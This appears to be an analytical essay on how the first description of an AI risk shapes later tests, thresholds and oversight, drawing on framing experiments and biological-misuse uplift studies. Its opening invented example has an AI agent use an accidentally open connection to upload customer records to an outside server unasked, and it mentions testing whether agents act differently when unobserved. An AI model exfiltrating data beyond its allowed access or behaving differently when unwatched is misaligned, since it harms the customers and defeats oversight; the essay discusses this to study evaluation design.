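# How early framings of a novel AI risk shape later evaluation criteria and oversight decisions

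## The claim that the first description of a risk shapes how it is tested and governed

Framing means describing a situation in a way that draws attention to some of its features and away from others. Social scientists have long studied it in news reports and opinion polls. Writers on AI policy have taken it up because new AI risks seldom have an agreed name, and someone has to describe them first, whether an engineer in an incident log, a journalist or a minister. Several of these writers hold that the first description affects later decisions, including which tests developers build, where regulators set limits and which agency takes charge. This claim is hard to prove because a good description and a good test can both follow from the same facts.

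In an invented example, a company is testing an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can run code, open files and use a network with little supervision. Its task is to tidy a database of customer records on a machine that is meant to be isolated. Halfway through, the agent finds an internet connection that engineers left open by mistake and uploads part of the database to a file-conversion service on an outside server. Nobody had told it to do this or forbidden it. It then completes the task correctly. Three people write up the event, and each gives it a different name.

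| First description | Supposed cause | Test it suggests | Worrying result | Likely overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security breach | A gap in the machine's isolation | Specialists try to get data out of the same set-up | One successful escape | The security team, then a cybersecurity or data-protection authority |
| Product defect | A design that falls short of what customers may expect | Engineers run thousands of ordinary tasks and count unwanted transfers | A failure rate above that of comparable products | A consumer-safety regulator, or a court in a liability case |
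| Sign of misaligned goals | A tendency the model acquired in training | Researchers give the agent a reason and a chance to send data out, and vary whether anyone seems to be watching | More transfers when nobody seems to be watching | The developer's safety board or a government AI safety institute |

Suppose the engineers now find that the agent uploads data in 3 of 1,000 ordinary runs. A product tester may find 0.3 percent tolerable if rival products do worse. The security team will count three breaches. A researcher who suspects misaligned goals learns little from the figure until she knows how those three runs differed from the rest. All of them accept the same log, and a careful company could run all three tests, but limited time and money affect how many it runs and which it runs first.

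### Frames, criteria, thresholds and decisions

Entman (1993) writes in *Framing* that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more ...". A complete frame defines a problem, names a cause, passes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. His example is the cold war frame in American news, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement and American support for the other side as the remedy. What a frame omits can guide an audience as much as what it includes. A frame for a risk is therefore a description that selects the risk's cause, its victims and the kind of remedy, and leaves out other features.

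An evaluation criterion defines what a test measures and which results count as good, bad or worrying. A threshold is a stated level of capability, harm or computing power at which a duty or safeguard begins. An oversight decision is a decision by a developer, regulator or court to permit, restrict, pause, inspect or investigate a system.

In an AI evaluation, people give a system tasks under set conditions, score what it does, and draw a conclusion about its capabilities (what it can do) or its propensities (what it tends to do unasked). Some evaluations are benchmarks, which give every system the same fixed tasks. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as adversaries and adapt their attacks to the system. The results can directly affect how a model is released. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies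 released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Before anyone can run such a test, someone has to decide which harm to look for. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) distinguish risk assessment, which identifies possible harms and sets out what an organisation will accept, from evaluation, which finds out whether those harms occur, how often and under what conditions. Without risk assessment, they argue, evaluation is "devoid of normative grounding". They also point out that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of certain general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols but gives little guidance on what an evaluation should contain, and that the risk framework of the American standards agency NIST does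 not specify how much evaluation is enough. Companies and officials have to fill that gap, and they could do so with an existing description of the danger.

### Three links and three readings

The claim about early framings combines three claims: the first description of a risk affects the evaluation criteria, the criteria affect the evidence, and the evidence affects oversight decisions.

At least some recommended practice deliberately derives evaluation criteria from the description of a risk. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to start from the decision at stake, describe the threat, derive the critical capabilities from that description and only then set a threshold. In their worked example, the decision-maker worries about employees who might attack infrastructure from within. The test therefore omits skill at researching a target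 from outside, which an insider hardly needs. This is advice, however, and evaluators may well work in another order.

A test yields evidence only about what it measures, so evidence of other problems has to come from elsewhere, such as complaints, incident reports or outside research. Sometimes it does come, but late. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. A developer who looked only at those benchmarks would have had no sign of the problem.

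According to the same report, highly consequential choices about releasing models rely "partially" on evaluations. Competition, politics and law also affect these choices. A description can also influence oversight directly, without changing how a risk is tested. For example, a minister who reads the words "security breach" may call in the cybersecurity agency before anyone has run a test. Such a case would show that wording affects oversight, but not that it affects evaluation criteria.

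Evidence for one link is therefore poor evidence for the whole chain. If each of the three links held in 70% of cases, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold in about 34% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

The claim has a strong, a moderate and a weak version. The strong version is that the first description, once it has taken hold, determines the tests and decisions regardless of what else is true of the hazard. One well-documented case in which people dropped the first description and changed course is enough to refute this as a general rule. The moderate version is that if people had first described the same hazard differently, a different test or overseer would have been more likely. The weak version is only that descriptions and outcomes are correlated.

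Suppose that 80 of 100 incidents first reported as breaches end up with a security agency, compared with 20 of 100 first reported as something else. That supports only the weak reading, because most of the first group may have been breaches. Supporting the moderate reading would require comparing the same incident under different labels. If only the weak reading is true, choosing words more carefully would not change the outcome. For a first description to matter more than later ones, something must also preserve its influence. The usual candidate is path dependence, a process in which early and partly accidental steps make some later outcomes more likely because each step reinforces itself.

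### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative to the claim is that the hazard itself determines both the description and the test. If data left through an open connection, engineers will call the event a breach and test the connection, without the word influencing the test. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), which drew on workshops convened by the European Commission's AI Office, lists a close tie to the risk under assessment among the marks of a suitable evaluation. Good practice would therefore almost certainly produce tests that match descriptions even if wording had no influence.

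What evaluators test also depends on what they can measure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, acknowledges that nobody can run a trial in which an amateur builds a biological weapon with a model's help, and gives a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen as a substitute. Gekker and colleagues require a capability threshold to be "reasonably convenient to measure". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review by Bean and colleagues, who screened 46,114 articles from 2018 to 2024 and examined 445 that dealt with benchmarks. They found that 27 percent of the benchmarks drew at least partly on convenience samples, meaning material that happened to be at hand. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which cites the same work, more than half had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition. These figures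 cover benchmarks in general, with no separate count for safety tests. When a benchmark has no settled concept, convenience can determine what goes into it, but a prevailing description can do so just as easily.

Cost also has legal weight in Europe. As Mougan and colleagues explain it, the principle of proportionality means that a regulator choosing between two equally effective evaluations should require only the less burdensome one. Their case study considers a malicious actor who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software, and compares three test methods that differ in realism and expense. A regulator might begin with the cheapest and move to the others if signs of higher risk appeared. In this case, the description of the risk determined which kind of test was considered, and the burden would determine which version was required, so framing and cost can both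 explain a single choice.

The last rival explanation is the interests of those who choose the words. Entman called the frame in a news text "the imprint of power", a record of which actors competed to dominate the text. AI developers are such actors. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) notes that they influence both how people talk about mitigating risk and the practices themselves, and that OpenAI's framework, which names the capabilities the company will track most closely, has influenced other developers' standards. A company powerful enough to get its preferred description adopted may be powerful enough to get its preferred rule without it. In that case, the description is a result of the company's influence, and replacing it would not change the rule.

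Evidence for the moderate reading therefore has to come from comparisons in which the first description varies while the hazard, the cost of measurement and the balance of interests stay roughly constant. Wording experiments can provide such comparisons for individual judgements, but for institutions, researchers have to look for pairs of cases that are nearly alike.

### How the claim stands in the literature

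Matthijs Maas gathered many of the arguments for the claim in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a literature review that lists 55 analogies for AI, from "black box" to "weapon". He distinguishes five stages at which metaphors affect technology policy. First, they affect what people invent and fund. In the early 1950s, Soviet ideologues rejected the comparison of humans with machines, and Soviet researchers came to treat computers as tools to think with. Second, they affect who studies a technology's impacts. The comparison of software code with legal text, for example, drew in legal scholars. Third, they help set the regulatory agenda. Campaigners who stressed gruesome injuries won support for bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, but had less success against "killer robots". Fourth, they affect policymaking. The word "product" points officials to product-safety law,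 which may miss risks that arise during development and harms to fundamental rights that don't resemble consumer harms. Fifth, they affect decisions in legislatures and courts. Whether lawmakers and judges liken a chatbot to a search engine or to a creator of content could decide whether its maker has the immunity that American law gives online platforms for what their users post.

Maas comes closest to discussing evaluation when he writes about national rivalry. He argues that the definition of "AI" a government adopts can affect which metrics it uses to compare countries, and so which country it believes is ahead. This example covers the links from description to criteria and from criteria to evidence, but Maas does not measure either one.

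Most of Maas's evidence consists of historical cases, and the rival explanations fit many of them. For over a decade the American military spoke of the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict beside land, sea, air and space, and Maas connects this with the military's larger role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command. But armed forces that wanted the role had reason to prefer the word. Maas also does not consider the effect of framing "absolute and irrevocable". In a 2011 experiment that he cites, people who read of crime as a "virus" put more weight on public-health measures than people who read of it as a "beast", yet law-and-order responses were still the majority in both groups. That result fits the moderate reading of the claim much better than the strong one.

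*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one manifesto from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity and wants an international "off switch". The investor Marc Andreessen treats regulation and stagnation as the real dangers. The Distributed AI Research Institute puts marginalised communities first and defends the refusal to build harmful systems. The paper examines each text's vision of the future, its view of the social order, the role it gives to science and technology, and how much room it leaves for human choice. It concludes that each text presents the future as largely fixed unless people adopt its remedy. It also finds similar assumptions in public policy, such as the 2023 American executive order, which used an amount of computing power (10²⁶ operations) as a regulatory trigger.

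This method can show that a manifesto and a policy resemble each other, but not that one affected the other, even though Oldenburg and Papyshev write in their abstract of narratives that "shape governance decisions". They use one text per camp and make no comparison with policies made where the narrative was absent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's text is from 2025, two years after the executive order, so any influence must have come from earlier statements of the same ideas. Convenience could also explain the threshold, because a count of operations is comparatively easy to state and check. Oldenburg and Papyshev concede that it is unclear whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other channel, and they suggest interviews with those involved. Interviews might trace how an idea entered a policy, but finding out whether different wording would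 have led to a different policy requires varying the wording.

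## What experiments show about framing and judgements of AI risk

In a framing experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to read different descriptions, changing the wording while keeping the hazard and the interests of those involved the same. Psychologists and political scientists have used this method for decades, and some of their recent experiments concern AI. The results bear on the moderate reading of the claim, that a different first description would have made a different outcome more likely, but they cover only individuals' judgements.

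### Equivalency and emphasis framing

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One group read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose A. A second group read about the same programmes, described by deaths instead of lives saved. They were told that 400 people would die under A, while B offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22 percent chose A. In both versions, B saves 200 people on average, the same number as A.

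Tversky and Kahneman explained such results with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point and weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. They tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble, but will gamble to avoid a sure loss. The words "200 saved" suggest a starting point where everyone dies, while "400 will die" suggests one where everyone lives.

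Equivalency framing states the same facts in logically equivalent words. An AI developer could report that a filter blocks 97 percent of dangerous requests or that it lets 3 percent through. A committee that would approve the filter after reading the first description but reject it after reading the second is making a mistake, because the filter is the same.

Emphasis framing stresses one true aspect of an issue over others. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, describe a classic example in which researchers asked people whether they would allow a hate group to hold a public rally. Participants who had first read an editorial about free speech were more tolerant of the rally than those who had read one about public safety. The editorials changed how much weight people gave to free speech and public safety. Both are relevant, so a reader who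 changed her mind may simply have thought of something she had overlooked.

Descriptions of AI risks are nearly always of this second kind. Calling an unplanned upload of customer records a "security breach" points to the network, and calling it a "sign of misaligned goals" points to the model's training. Neither description follows from the other, and both could be accurate. An experiment can therefore show that a description changed someone's judgement without showing that the judgement got worse. To show that it got worse, researchers would also need an independent standard, such as whether the test people chose would have found the actual fault. Because these descriptions are not equivalent, the 50-point swing in the disease problem is also a poor guide to how much a new name for an AI risk would matter.

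### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) tested whether the metaphor used to describe crime affects how people want to respond to it, in an experiment that Maas cites in his review of AI analogies. Participants read a short report on rising crime in Addison, a fictitious American city. The report opened by calling crime either a wild beast preying on the city or a virus infecting it. Participants then said in their own words what the city should do, and those who had read about a beast favoured enforcement more strongly. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, a follow-up study, reports that Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the effect again in a second experiment, in which the texts differed only in the word "beast" or "virus".

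They later reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) that readers were mostly unaware of this influence. Few participants named the metaphor as a reason for their answer, and the effect appeared even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read. If the same is true of evaluators, asking them whether a label affected their choice of test would reveal little.

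The effect's reliability is less clear. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, a 2015 reply by the original researchers, reported that people's choices, and their understanding of one of the answer options, had shifted since 2011. The researchers therefore analysed the full pattern of choices instead of sorting the answers into two groups. They also reanalysed another laboratory's data and found an effect of the metaphor after accounting for participants' attitudes to crime. Both steps are defensible, since an answer that meant "reform" to readers in one year may mean "enforcement" to readers a few years later. But each adjustment also gives researchers another chance to find an effect, and an effect that appears only after adjustment is unlikely to be large.

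Writers on AI often overstate how conclusive this research is. Stone's *Narrative Frames* (2026) is a typology of 49 kinds of metaphor for analysing debates on AI policy. It calls metaphors "highly persuasive" and cites the crime research among the evidence that they can overcome fixed biases. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) write in *From tools to thieves* that the virus metaphor caused people to endorse rehabilitation over punishment, but in the 2011 experiment the metaphor only made enforcement somewhat less popular.

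To find out which metaphors people already use for AI, Cheng and colleagues asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" between May 2023 and August 2024. They assigned 10,629 of the roughly 11,790 usable answers to 20 common metaphors, and measured how human-like, warm and competent each answer made AI seem. Together, the metaphors and these measures accounted for 21 percent of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18 percent of the variation in their willingness to adopt it. People who compared AI to a thief tended to trust it less, but their distrust could easily have led them to choose that metaphor. These figures therefore support only the weaker claim that metaphors and attitudes towards AI are associated.

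### Human-like wording and alarming content

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effects of wording about AI. Anthropomorphic language attributes human abilities or characteristics to something that is not human. Critics argue that this language misleads the public about what AI systems are, which could affect how people rank the risks.

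Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues recruited 900 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Two packets concerned large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and two concerned recommendation systems, which select products or videos for a user. The two packets on each topic had the same substance but different wording. One packet on language models stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth packet, "Doomsday", contained articles about catastrophic risks. After excluding people who did poorly on a reading test, the researchers had 815 participants, 718 who had read a neutral packet and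 97 who had read the Doomsday packet.

They analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. A factor of 10 in favour of an effect means that the data are ten times as probable if the effect exists as if it does not. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can also yield evidence that an effect is absent or very small. The researchers compared 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans may lose control of it, and how far testing can reduce its risks. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of anthropomorphic wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other, which was whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes, was inconclusive for five, and weakly favoured an effect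 on the one about teachers. The evidence favoured no effect on confidence in safety testing in every analysis.

People who read the Doomsday packet became less positive about AI's impact on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less confident in safety testing (a Bayes factor of about 37). The evidence was inconclusive on whether they changed their views about whether humans may lose control of AI, and it favoured no change in how much responsibility they assigned to users or developers.

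Two features of the design make the Doomsday result weaker than the Bayes factors suggest. Hou and colleagues compared each of these 97 people's answers only with that person's earlier answers, so part of the change could come from answering a survey twice or from guessing what the researchers expected. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, and every participant received the two sets in the same order. If the second set tended to get more sceptical answers, confidence would seem to fall whatever people had read. The question about AI's overall impact was the same both times, so that result is more secure.

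Even if both changes are real, they are not evidence of framing in the narrow sense, because the Doomsday articles made claims that the neutral packets did not, such as that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Someone who learns of a danger and becomes more worried is reacting to content. Hou and colleagues conclude that substance may matter more than style, and they cite an earlier experiment in which anthropomorphic wording did not affect trust in an AI system. They also point out that a single reading session cannot rule out slower effects. Nearly all participants had presumably encountered descriptions of AI as human-like for years before 2026, and another eight pages may have added little.

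### Whether fear of one risk displaces concern about another

Some critics of warnings about human extinction argue that stories about a future catastrophe divert attention from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If so, the first description of a risk would matter even when everything in it was true, because concern for one group of victims would reduce concern for another.

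Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea on 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of a single newspaper so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated several possible outcomes. The first experiment asked whether AI was capable of causing them, the second asked how likely they were and how great their impact would be, and the third asked all three questions.

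The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms also rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. In the third, that increase was smaller and no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. If concern were a fixed quantity, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

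One result suggested that reading about existential risks distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, the difference was small, non-significant and in the other direction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if none of them were true, about three would still pass the usual 5 percent test by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). The result from the second experiment therefore deserves little weight. Participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

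In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaign messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when messages address nearer harms such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. They support this with a test of messages on 1,063 people. Their aim was to find out what mobilises the public, not what people would want regulators to test.

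These results are evidence against the idea that worrying about one AI risk makes people worry less about another. They are less informative about organisations, because a survey respondent can rate both risks highly, but a laboratory with ten evaluators cannot assign all ten to biological weapons and all ten to biased decisions. If a description raised concern about one risk and left concern about the other unchanged, the laboratory could still move staff from the second to the first.

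### The attention of state legislators

Schiff and Schiff ran an experiment with an AI think tank in late 2021, emailing more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators about AI policy (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). They randomly assigned six versions of the email. Each contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and emphasised either technological competition or ethical implications. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes two of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and the other about the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error.

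Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting who clicked on the links in the email and who registered for or attended a webinar on AI. Compared with the background email, expert information increased engagement by 28 percent and stories increased it by 34 percent, and they conclude that the two were equally effective. They found no difference in engagement between emails that emphasised competition and those that emphasised ethics, regardless of political party. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy responded more to both stories and expert information.

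The description of the issue, the part of the experiment that most resembles a choice between rival frames, had no measurable effect on attention. But a click shows only that someone was interested. Two legislators who attend the same webinar, one because of Chinese competition and the other because of a wrongful arrest, may ask different questions and later support different bills. Schiff and Schiff did not measure views or votes, so the experiment cannot show whether the emphasis affected what legislators wanted to do about AI. Aides, rather than legislators, may also have read many of the emails.

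### How long the first frame lasts

None of these AI experiments tested whether an effect lasted for weeks or survived a rival description, but research on other political issues has. Druckman and colleagues describe experiments, published by Dennis Chong and James Druckman in 2010, in which participants read one argument about a policy and, days or weeks later, often read an opposing one. For example, some people first read that limiting urban sprawl would preserve open space and later read that it would raise the cost of housing. They ended up opposing the limits. In most cases the effect of the first argument had faded by the time participants read the second, and the more recent argument prevailed.

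The later argument had less of an advantage when the issue was the Patriot Act, the American counter-terrorism law of 2001. People who had formed a strong opinion after the first argument also tended to keep it. In studies that gave people strong arguments from both sides at the same time, the arguments largely cancelled each other out.

Druckman, Fein and Leeper suspected that the usual design favoured the later argument because participants typically received nothing relevant between the two sessions. Outside a laboratory, people can look up more information or hear the same argument again. Between November 2010 and February 2011, they ran an experiment on health care reform with 547 students and local residents at Northwestern University. After reading the first frame, some participants could choose further information, and others received that frame several times. The result reversed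 in both situations, with people keeping the opinion they had formed after the first frame and rejecting the later frame.

The researchers' explanation is that people who have accepted a first frame look for information that agrees with it and judge opposing arguments to be weaker. The agreeing information then makes them more certain, just as repetition would, and therefore harder to persuade. The experiment supports this account only indirectly, because the researchers did not vary how certain people were and so could not test whether certainty caused the resistance. Health care was also the subject of intense public debate at the time, so the first frame in the experiment was not the first that participants had heard.

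This last difficulty applies even more to experiments on AI. People surveyed in 2024 or 2026 already have some view of the technology, and a new description competes with all the earlier ones. Such a survey can measure the effect of one more description, but it may underestimate the effect of the first description of a hazard nobody has heard of, as well as any effect that earlier descriptions have already had.

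### Evaluators and regulators

The participants in all these studies were members of the public or worked in legislators' offices. None of the experiments tested the people who design AI evaluations, set thresholds or decide whether a company may release a system, and it is hard to predict how they would differ. These professionals are likely to have firmer opinions about AI than most survey respondents, and people with strongly held attitudes are less susceptible to framing. The professionals also know more of the facts that a description leaves out. But they choose much of what they read, and they may see the same description in one internal document after another. The first frame prevailed under those conditions in the health care experiment.

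The evidence suggests that a change of wording alone has a small effect on most people's judgements of AI, and that a frame's influence tends to fade unless repetition or selective reading reinforces it. If the same is true of evaluators, a first description could influence their work years later only if something other than individual memory preserved it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)*, a review of the risks of human-like descriptions, similarly treats Hoes and Gilardi's finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention unresolved. The remaining question is whether an organisation can turn a passing description into a test or rule that its staff keep using after they have forgotten the description.

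## How a description becomes a test and a threshold

Anyone who designs a test for a risk must choose at least five things: whose action to measure, what to compare it with, what to count as one unit (one reply, one task or a year of use), which scale to use, and what result should trigger action. A description of the risk can suggest an answer to each, and the finished test keeps those answers.

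Biological misuse is a useful case because researchers have published several of the studies in detail. Companies and researchers have often described the danger as AI giving novices more help than the internet already does. OpenAI was still warning especially about people with little or no scientific expertise in June 2025, according to Fortune (2025). This description leads almost directly to an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than without it.

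At least two other descriptions of the risk were possible, and each suggests a different study. One is that a model might help trained biologists work faster or do something new. Another is that the danger might lie in the model's absolute capability, meaning what it can do or explain regardless of who is asking and what else they could consult.

| Choice | Help for novices | Help for experts | Absolute capability |
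|---|---|---|---|
| Whose action | People with little training | Trained biologists | The model alone |
| Compared with | Similar people who have only the internet | Similar biologists using their usual tools | A fixed standard, such as an expert's answers |
| Unit | A task or a whole procedure | A research problem | One question or set of instructions |
| Scale | Increase in the share who succeed | Time saved, or new problems solved | Share of answers that are correct |
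| Trigger | A stated gain over the internet group | A result that experts could not reach before | A score at or above the standard |

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for testing such dangers, used the third description. It recommended testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it tends to use them for harm. Its list of nine capabilities includes "weapons acquisition", which covers a model that could give actionable instructions for making a biological weapon. It proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong goals. This rule involves no comparison with the internet, so evaluators who chose to measure uplift a few months later had a published alternative.

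### Two studies from early 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) distinguishes two ways a model could increase biological risk: by increasing access to information about known threats, or by helping to create new ones. The company chose to test access, which it considered the more immediate risk because current models were best at bringing existing information together. Its three design principles were that the test needed human participants, had to bring out everything the model could do, and had to measure improvement over existing resources.

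The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone completed five written research tasks of about 20 to 30 minutes each, and experts marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised average accuracy scores by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students on a ten-point scale. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although the company noted that a single test of total accuracy would have reached significance.

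The biologists used a research version of the model that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version, which refused at least once in roughly one in ten conversations. The biologists' larger gain may therefore be due to the version they used and not to their training. This is a weakness in a study of access, because the less experienced participants had the less helpful model.

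OpenAI also had to decide how much help would be worrying. It used a score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every question, but again the differences were not statistically significant. The company acknowledged that nobody yet knew what increase in access would be dangerous. The phrase "beyond the internet" suggests a control group but doesn't indicate where to set the threshold.

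RAND, an American research organisation, made the same comparison in a different way. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of three to play hostile groups and plan an attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Three additional teams with models took part in one scenario. Experts then scored the plans separately for biological and operational feasibility, each on a scale from 1 to 9.

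RAND combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for operations would receive a 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it a 5. This choice reflects the view that an attack fails if either part is unworkable.

Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a model, and they thought that differences in the teams' skills and approaches probably mattered more than access to a model. But only four teams worked without one, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. The team members were also researchers with relevant experience, so the study did not test novices. The shared description of the danger left test designers with many choices. OpenAI and RAND both used internet access as the baseline, but OpenAI measured individuals answering short questions,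 while RAND measured teams planning for weeks.

The published conclusion was broader than what the study measured. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) reports that RAND concluded chatbots do not make biological attacks by terrorists or other private groups any more likely. The study compared written plans made with models available in summer 2023. RAND was more careful in its own list of findings, stating that the research did not measure how far those models were from the knowledge an attacker would need.

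### From written answers to laboratory work

OpenAI's study also gave reason to doubt its starting point, because dangerous information turned out to be easier to find online than the company had expected. Access to a laboratory and practical expertise therefore seemed more likely to be the real obstacles. A test of written answers cannot show whether a model helps people overcome either one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) kept the concern with novices and the comparison with the internet, but measured practical work. As a substitute for building a weapon, the researchers chose five laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly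 assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Staff judged the results without knowing which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models reducing success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

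The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. They calculated that, at the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial's results look different under other measures. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, but the researchers devised it after seeing how few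 people had finished. Someone worried about complete novices producing a virus would look at the 5.2 percent figure, while someone worried about people getting past the early obstacles would look at the steps.

The trial also has limits that affect all these measures. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project. They used models from mid-2025, and many participants may not have used them as effectively as possible. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

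Developers who agree that the danger is help for novices can still respond to the same null result in opposite ways, depending on their rule for adding safeguards. This trial gives no reason to act if the rule is to add them once a trial demonstrates uplift, but it does if the rule is to add them until a trial rules out a doubling, because the interval extends to 2.62. OpenAI had noted in 2024 that common statistical methods are designed to avoid false alarms, while missing a warning about a dangerous model may do far more harm. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding on safeguards.

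### What the other descriptions would have measured

If the worry had been that models would help experts, Hong and colleagues would have needed to recruit biologists who could already complete the procedure, and to record whether a model saved them time or helped them do something new. OpenAI included biologists in its study but gave them tasks about known threats. Answers scored low for innovation throughout, perhaps because participants had no reason to abandon techniques they knew worked. OpenAI left the question of whether models could help create new threats to later tests.

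Results from novices may also be a poor guide to how experts would perform. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask precise questions and spot a model's mistakes, while novices may not recognise a wrong answer. In their trial, the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. A trained biologist might have corrected these errors and still benefited from the rest, but the trial can't show whether that is so.

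A test of absolute capability needs no participants. Hong and colleagues note that leading models already outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol design and troubleshooting. Those results would seem alarming, but in the trial the models made no clear difference to how many people finished. The choice of criterion changed the evidence considerably, even though the models came from roughly the same period.

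In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They favour benchmarks that assess how well a model guides a user through the elements needed for success. RAND researchers had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2024. They had asked a different question, but models had also improved by 2025, so the different question can explain only part of the change.

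### Doubling the baseline or adding ten points

Evaluators who agree on the participants and the task still have to choose a scale. In an invented example, two trials each compare a group with access to a model against a group without it. The first trial tests novices and the second tests laboratory technicians.

| Trial | Success without model | Success with model | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
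|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 10% | 2.0 | 5 points | 2.11 |
| Technicians | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 points | 2.25 |

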